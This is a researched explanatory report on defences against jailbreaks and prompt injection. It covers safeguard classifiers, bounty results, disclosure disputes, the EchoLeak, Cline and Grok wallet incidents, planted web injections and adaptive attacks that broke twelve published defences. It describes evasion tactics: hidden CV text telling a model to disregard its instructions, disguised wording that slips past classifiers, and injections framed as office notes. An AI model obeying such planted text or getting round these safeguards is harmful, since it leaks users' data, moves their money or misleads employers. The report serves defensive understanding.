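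Even 91.5% isn't much protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test. Adaptive testing matters as much for language models as for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve published defences.

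### Classifiers that read the conversation

A safeguard classifier is a separate model, or a small add-on to the main one, that estimates whether a conversation is harmful. The provider blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. An attacker then has to get the main model to answer and get that answer past the classifier.

Anthropic's first version, from early 2025, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. In Anthropic's automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The system needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real customer traffic.

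Attackers found a gap between the two classifiers. A request scattered through harmless text could pass the first, and an answer in disguised wording could pass the second, which didn't see the request. Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system in three steps:

1. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. This catches more disguises but costs more.
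2. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes roughly a tenth of the traffic to an expensive one. It can afford many false alarms, because it only escalates and doesn't refuse.
3. A "linear probe" replaces the cheap classifier. It takes numbers that the main model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability of harm. Smoothing over many tokens stops one odd word from triggering it.

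They tested each version with a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of these with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one got it to answer all eight.

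| Safeguard | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

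The extra computation falls sharply, from 23% to less than 1% if the first row adds as much as the original system did. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final rate of wrong refusals, 0.05%, with the original 0.38%. But their own version of the old design wrongly refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall is due to something other than the new design.

The robustness figures are based on very few successful jailbreaks. At the first row's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time by chance. The participants also attacked different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools, so a zero in the last column doesn't mean that none exist.

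OpenAI uses a similar design for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then checks them against the company's policy. On deliberately difficult test sets, the full system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards hinder some legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

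### Account monitoring

A provider can also look for patterns across a customer's conversations. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then tighten the account's filters, ask the user to apply for a programme for vetted professionals, or ban the account. Astra also refuses more kinds of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk.

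This works best when an attack needs many steps. Using the 80.6% figure for cybersecurity and the unrealistic assumption that each miss is independent, someone who needs five harmful answers in a row without being caught would succeed about once in 3,600 tries. With a universal jailbreak, the misses are not independent, because a method that gets past the classifier once will probably do so again. Providers therefore worry far more about universal jailbreaks than about single bad answers.

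The extra computing and the number of wrongly restricted accounts are harder to determine, and OpenAI's description of its process gives neither figure. OpenAI does call account enforcement "a coarse tool", because security researchers can look like attackers. Defending against jailbreaks can also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that it can study and stop jailbreaks.

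### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The clearest sign of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse. They found one for the first system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took them over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

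That is an improvement, but it comes from comparing two systems in biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it usually found them much more easily outside biology.

Anthropic's bounty results suggest that the time needed to find a jailbreak has risen further for weapons questions. The four universal jailbreaks against the old classifiers took 27 hours on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. The only high-risk jailbreak against the newest system took 30 hours and wasn't universal. Participants reported some of these hours themselves, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the institute's.

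In 2026, a few hours was still often enough to find a jailbreak for cybersecurity requests. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and that these jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

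Unlike a real attacker, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy, and could see immediately whether a classifier had flagged them. An outsider would probably need longer to find jailbreaks. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

Anthropic had a better result with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The institute, the US government and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that no one had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June.

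Companies differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that testers who tried the same attacks on four frontier models found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. The industry group MLCommons tested 39 models, and all were less safe under jailbreak attack than in ordinary use. The UK institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into defences, so the fortyfold increase is weak evidence about models from companies that put in less.

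### A security flaw or a content-policy failure?

This question became a political dispute after the release of Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

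Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models, all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), company officials told the administration that the finding did not show a flaw in Fable's safety systems. The White House held that Anthropic must find and patch jailbreaks itself and report them to the government, according to Gadget Review, which cited the Washington Examiner.

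Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The company had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. These programmes cover problems such as someone breaking into another person's account. A jailbreaker usually stays in their own account and gets text that the provider didn't want to produce, which looks more like a moderation problem. Google says that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to report them through tools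 inside its products.

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, the feedback button gave no acknowledgement and no way to describe the method behind a bad answer. Barton-Cooper also emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. They want companies to treat jailbreaks like software vulnerabilities. The finder would report the problem privately, the company would have a limited time to fix it, and the finder could then publish a general account.

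OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of weapons-related jailbreaks, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that can keep problems secret even after they are fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and alert every affected company. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing.

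Treating jailbreaks as security flaws means deciding which ones are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The score depends on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but would score 0 now that every scanner detects it. The Amazon finding was minor by that standard, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives it a low score.

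The comparison with software security is convincing for universal jailbreaks because they involve a deliberate attacker, potential victims and a provider who can respond. But Google has a point about the fix. A software patch can remove a faulty line of code, while a retrained classifier only makes a family of attacks less likely to work, and the same method may still work on another company's model. Publishing full details after a fix is therefore riskier than for most software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal accounts for this by keeping the prompts and harmful outputs confidential even after the researcher goes public.

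## Prompt injection through text the model reads

Prompt injection gets a language model to treat untrusted text as instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types this text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in something the model reads while working for someone else, so the attack can succeed even when the user and the provider both want the system to work as intended.

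In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it instead of translating it. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023.

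An early target was a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president. This was direct injection, and it mostly embarrassed the startup. Indirect injection is more dangerous because the attacker needs no access to the system and the victim may never see the injected text.

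### A CV that asks for approval

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. With some details filled in, the attack could go like this:

1. The employer's developer writes an instruction that tells the model to score each CV from 0 to 10 against the job requirements. The tool forwards any CV that scores 8 or more to a recruiter.
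2. A candidate adds a line of white text on a white background. It tells the system to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. A person who opens the file sees only an empty margin.
3. The tool extracts the text from the file. This discards colours and font sizes, so the hidden line now looks the same as the rest of the CV.
4. The tool joins the instruction and the CV into one sequence of tokens and sends it to the model.
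5. The model computes the most likely continuation. If the hidden line has enough influence, that continuation is a high score, and the recruiter receives a weak candidate with a strong recommendation.

Suppose the employer's instruction is 60 tokens long and the candidate's CV is 900. The model receives 960 numbers, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". The word "approve" normally has the same number whether the employer or the candidate wrote it.

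If the developer pasted everything into one message, only the wording shows where the instruction ends and the CV begins. A more careful developer would put the CV in a separate message with its own role marker, but only training makes the model treat that message differently. No separate code checks whether the score came from the candidate's experience or from the hidden line.

The tool can't solve this by ignoring the CV, because the CV is supposed to affect the score. It also can't delete every request, since honest applicants often write "please invite me to an interview". The difference between that sentence and the hidden line is whether the model treats it as information about the candidate or as an order.

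### Why the cure for SQL injection may not work here

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fixable, unlike SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases. This difference makes it dangerous, in David C's view, to see prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, as many security engineers do.

**Keeping instructions and data apart prevents SQL injection.** Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting the name a visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor can type text that ends the name early and adds a second command, such as one that deletes the customer table. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank where the name should go, and sending the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, whatever it contains. David C writes that this kind of attack is now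 rare on websites.

Giving a language model separate inputs for instructions and data doesn't help if the model mixes their contents afterwards. Parameterised queries work because the database itself enforces the separation. Willison hoped for separate inputs to language models in 2022, but Niel Thiart then pointed out to him that one OpenAI model already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

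David C's second premise is that a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data that anyone could enforce. This is true of the mechanism, but a model may still be able to learn the distinction. Models rarely confuse French and English, though they have no separate channels for those either. OpenAI relies on this ability to learn when it trains models to rank instructions by source, using five roles.

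A model's learned distinction between instructions and data is only a tendency, and attackers can search for exceptions. Recognising an injection also doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it. The tests in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) included six cases in which a model explicitly identified the malicious instruction and then followed it, for example by switching to German.

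Another approach is to mark where each piece of text came from. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, proposes wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model never to obey commands inside the tags. David C agrees that marking data can make injection harder.

Khodayari and colleagues' results suggest that such cues help. The researchers took 100 different injections from real web pages, gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when the page had been reduced to plain text, like the CV in the example. The rate was 1.1% for both a structured snapshot of the displayed page and the page's HTML code, and 0.2% for the server's full response.

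The last two formats look safer than they are because they were too long for some models, and 20.3% and 25.8% of their runs, respectively, ended in an error. The snapshot's error rate was only 3.5%, so it gives the fairest comparison with plain text. Even so, part of its improvement may come from hidden text that the snapshot left out.

**The model is an "inherently confusable deputy".** A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. In a textbook case, a compiler is allowed to change a system's billing file, but its user isn't. The user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler check the user's permissions instead of its own.

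That check requires knowing who made the request. If an assistant reads ten emails and then tries to send a file, the request may have come from its user or from any of the ten senders, and the model's output contains no reliable record of the source. David C therefore thinks that the usual fix for a confused deputy is unavailable, and that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of expecting to eliminate them.

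The best objection is that ordinary code outside the model could keep this record, tracking which text the model has read and restricting its tools accordingly. David C endorses a simple version of this, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privileges. This limits what a confused deputy can do but doesn't prevent the confusion. In the recruiting tool, the rule would stop instructions in a candidate's CV from making the model open other applicants' files. It would not protect the score, because the tool has to base the score on text the candidate wrote.

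David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. That seems right for current models, because training and tags only make them better at guessing which text is an instruction. The argument doesn't prove that a complete fix is impossible, and he doesn't claim that it does. Someone could still design a model that enforces the separation between instructions and data internally.

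### What people have planted on the web

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how common these attacks are. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Over half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials that discuss the attack. After review, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Targeted searches of two other databases, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387.

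The table shows their apparent goals. Some injections have more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent goal | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Don't train on or reuse this page |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
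| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task, for no evident purpose |

Most of these injections are part of a conflict between website owners and the bots that copy their content. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators planted 80.6% of the injections themselves. A notice that forbids AI training counts as an attack if it makes a model act against its user's wishes, even though the notice may seem reasonable.

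Prompt injection used as a defense can also go too far. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as an anti-abuse measure, used prompts to try to get local data and operating instructions from AI agents. The company says it will stop.

The CV attack in the NCSC's example also occurs in practice. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that promoted job candidates. Some application forms, in turn, contain an instruction meant to expose applicants who let an AI agent fill in the form.

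About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code and the headers that a server sends before the page. The share rises to 87% when text hidden by its colour, size or position is included. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 test runs, or 1.6%. Small models were the most vulnerable, following it in 8.0% of runs on plain text. Closed commercial models followed it in 5 of their 800 runs and explicitly flagged it in a quarter of the 800.

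These rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The injections were mostly crude, generic text, and 99% of them contained a direct instruction to drop the task, partly because the researchers searched for such phrases. That search would have missed planted text that read like a polite business request, and the researchers acknowledge their count is a lower bound. The models also had no tools, so the tests measured whether an injection changed a summary, not whether it could make an agent send a file.

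Google searched several editions of the same archive specifically for malicious cases. Its researchers filtered pages for phrases typical of prompt injections, had the Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could amount to very few cases.

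The injections Google found were of low quality. Most were pranks, experiments by individual site owners, or attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business. One page was designed to lure bots to a second page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but Google saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

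Both studies mostly missed social media and other pages behind a login. They also predate some more worrying reports. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

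### Three attacks on deployed systems

**EchoLeak (2025).** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal this information by sending the employee a single email, without logging in or using Copilot.

The email's hidden instructions were worded like an ordinary request to a human colleague, which got them past Microsoft's injection detector. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then put confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address without the employee clicking on anything.

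The attack could reach anything that Copilot could read for that employee. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the researchers published their findings, and knew of no attack on a customer.

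EchoLeak began with prompt injection, but it also relied on a filter that missed one way of writing links and an approved Microsoft service that would pass requests on to an outside server. These were ordinary software weaknesses, and fixing either could have stopped the automatic leak even if the model still followed the injected instructions.

**Cline (2026).** In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up an automated workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read the problem reports filed on Cline's public GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed the reports. An attacker could therefore run commands on that machine by writing instructions to Claude in a report's title.

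The workflow had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the system that published new releases, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials. The researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the weakness on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. When he went public on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but it deleted the wrong credential and left an exposed one active.

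In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the break-in to a report that an unknown person filed in late January after copying Khan's public test material. On 17 February, an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool appeared and stayed available for about eight hours. It installed the AI agent OpenClaw on users' computers.

OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the impact on users as low. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point, but he objects to calling the incident low-severity. Both views are reasonable. The harm was small because the intruder chose to install OpenClaw, but the same access could have delivered malware to every developer who updated that morning.

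**Grok's wallet (2026).** In May 2026 an attacker used Grok, which answers posts on X, to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the chatbot's account. Another bot, Bankr, had created the wallet and carried out transactions when Grok's account asked for them. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital token, which apparently unlocked its ability to make transfers.

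The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English and tagged Bankr in its public reply, and Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that its reporters couldn't check the original message, which had been deleted.

The transfer was worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr says about 80% of the money came back, which leaves perhaps $30,000 to $40,000 in dispute. If the reports are right, Grok only translated text, which is harmless for a chatbot to do. The serious mistake was letting a chatbot that repeats strangers' words in public authorise payments.

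### Many demonstrations, few known losses

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first on its 2026 list for language-model applications. Researchers keep showing that these attacks work, but there are few confirmed cases of serious harm (Coker, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

This is partly because demonstrations are easy to count and are meant to be harmless. A researcher needs one success under favourable conditions, and then reports it so the company can fix the problem. This happened with EchoLeak and with ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature through a user's Gmail.

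Some demonstrations also get counted as prompt injection when they aren't. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July. In one case, a malicious browser extension could trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome by forging a user's click. This worked because the program never checked whether the click was real, an ordinary bug that a programmer can fix.

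Attackers also have to find prompt injection worthwhile. According to Google, it used to seem exotic and difficult, and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. Criminals who can get in with a stolen password also have little reason to try injection.

Text planted on a random web page also has to reach a vulnerable model. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and 1.6% of these injections work, an agent that reads pages at random would follow one about once in 8 million pages. Most of the injections it followed would only make it write nonsense. This estimate is very rough, and it doesn't apply to targeted attacks, in which the attacker sends the text directly to the model, for example by emailing a particular company's assistant.

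Finally, some losses may go unnoticed. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image. ShadowLeak would have sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's company couldn't see the transfer. An employer who interviews the wrong candidate because of a hidden line in a CV has even less reason to suspect an attack.

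The low number of known losses is therefore decent evidence that prompt injection has not yet caused widespread, visible damage, but much weaker evidence about the next few years, because agents are gaining the ability to pay, publish and send things on their own. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but according to David C, the attacks only peaked around 2010, once databases had become a core part of many websites. Developers have had more warning this time, since Cefalu reported prompt injection before most of these products existed. Even so, Cline gave every GitHub user a way to run commands on its machines, and didn't fix the flaw for more than five weeks after Khan reported it.

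## Whether prompt injection can be prevented

Developers can try to stop a model from following instructions planted in the content it reads. They can also assume that it will sometimes follow them, and use ordinary code to limit what it can do. So far, nobody has built a model that reliably avoids following planted instructions. Limits in code can rule out some kinds of harm, but they make agents less useful, and a deceived model can still do damage within them.

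Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. In each security case, an agent works on a user's task, such as paying a bill, and reads something that contains an injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses this benchmark because software checks whether the attack changed the simulated environment, so an attack doesn't count as successful if the model only talks about sending money.

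Testers also measure utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. A model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that stops whenever it finds an injection leaves the user's task unfinished. It has to ignore the planted text and still use the rest of the document.

### Three ways to make a model resist

Filters are the easiest defence to add because they require no changes to the main model. They work like the safeguard classifiers that providers use against jailbreaks, but look for injections in the text an agent reads. Most are small models trained on harmless text and known attacks.

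Developers can also set untrusted text apart by adding markers or encoding it, a technique called spotlighting. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the genuine request comes last in the model's input.

In adversarial fine-tuning, developers train the model on documents that contain injections, so that it learns to continue the user's task. The design in *StruQ* (2024) is based on the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. The application supplies instructions and data as separate inputs, and developers train the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

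### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Defences of all three kinds have performed very well against fixed sets of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

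One of the main attacks was an automated search in which a language model writes candidate injections, software tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the model then varies the best ones. Another attack also retrained the attacking model on its scores. The researchers also ran a public competition with over 500 participants, because people often find tricks that automated searches miss. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

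| Defence | Approach | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | Every case tested |
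| MELON | Compares two runs | 95% |

The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. They did no better, with success rates of 98% and 100%.

Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The adaptive attacks often presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the planted step appears to serve it. Against the fine-tuned models, most successful attacks imitated a system message, the kind of text those models had been trained to follow.

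The attacks that passed the filters often looked like routine office notes, such as a company policy on logging calendar changes. A filter strict enough to block these would also block many real ones.

The MELON defence was easier to beat when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text it read and not from the user. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of the defence. With one, the attacking model soon found injections that took effect only in the first run, and the rate rose to 95%.

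These percentages overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large computing budget, and their search had access to a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails a company's assistant gets much less feedback. Filters also remain useful against crude attacks, which make up most of the injections found on the public web.

But an attacker can succeed with much less information. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an automated attacker that gets only a few tries, doesn't know which defence it faces, and learns only whether each injection worked. The defence PIGuard blocked every attack in the fixed benchmark on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker succeeded against it 28.0% of the time.

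### Training on more attacks

If fine-tuned models fail against new attacks, an obvious remedy is to train them on more attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful automated attacker produces better training data. It used two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect injections that worked against two small open-weight models. PISmith broke more of the training tasks and collected more injections against both models. On Qwen3-4B, for example, it broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

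They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the actions it would have taken without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it acts freely and receives a reward of

*r = U × (1 − A)*

where U is 1 if it completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Finally, they ran three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

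| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger set left the agent easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons, but only the first row shows a big difference. With 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so two of the other differences amount to a single case and the third to two cases. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections). These results suggest that more attacks don't reliably give more protection, but they are too weak to show that more attacks do harm.

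He and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that an automated attacker rewarded for every success will find one trick that works and rephrase it thousands of times. They used a language model to break the injections down into underlying strategies, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at around 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds.

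Their own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for successful strategies that it hasn't used before, and reached about 0.60 on the same test. Across three models, adaptive attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time against agents trained with the full method, and those agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. The result is promising, but it comes from the designers' own tests, and several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good when their designers tested them.

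The older training methods also seriously reduced utility. Without any attack, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of AgentDojo's tasks before training and only 15.46% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. One likely reason is that the model learns to stop whenever a harmless document contains something phrased like a command. Reinforcement learning usually did less damage, but its reward doesn't distinguish between two different mistakes. An agent that ignores the injection and then gives up on the user's task scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

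### What happens when the attacker tries again

As with jailbreaks, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection if an attacker can easily try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which "very strong" attacks got past Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

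If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If attempts were independent, p = 0.047 would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates are lower, so the attempts are correlated. An attack that has failed many times in some situation is more likely than average to fail there again.

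A simple model fits the numbers well. Suppose that 63% of the test situations are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and that the rest resist every attack in the benchmark. The expected success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three data points can't establish that this model is correct, but it shows how an average can combine situations where the attacker always fails with situations where a patient attacker almost always succeeds. An attacker who can send injections by email can also easily make a hundred attempts.

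Opus 4.5 still did better than its rivals. The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. It is unclear which tasks the Opus figures cover, because *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same percentages to a test of coding agents.

The model is also about a year old, and companies don't all publish comparable figures. In an early 2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic had published attack success rates for up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI's system card had no equivalent. Without success rates for repeated attempts, a customer can't tell whether a 5% failure rate means that a few attacks work reliably or that every attack has a small chance of working. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a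 statement that Narisetty and colleagues quote.

### One request through CaMeL

The other strategy is to accept that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. Its best-known example is CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a request much like this one: "Send the report to the colleague who asked for it. You'll find the details in my meeting notes."

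Suppose that other people can edit the notes, and an outsider has added a line meant to make the assistant use the outsider's address. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. **It makes a plan from the trusted request.** A "privileged" language model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It doesn't see the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form looks like this:

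```
notes = read_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Who asked for the report?", notes)
report = fetch_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

2. **It fetches the notes and tags them.** An interpreter, which is ordinary hand-written code, runs the program line by line. It attaches a tag to the notes that records where they came from.

3. **It extracts the address.** A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes. This model has no tools and can only return text, here in the form of an email address. The planted line may well deceive it into returning the outsider's address. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the notes.

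4. **It fetches the report.** The tag on the report records who may read it.

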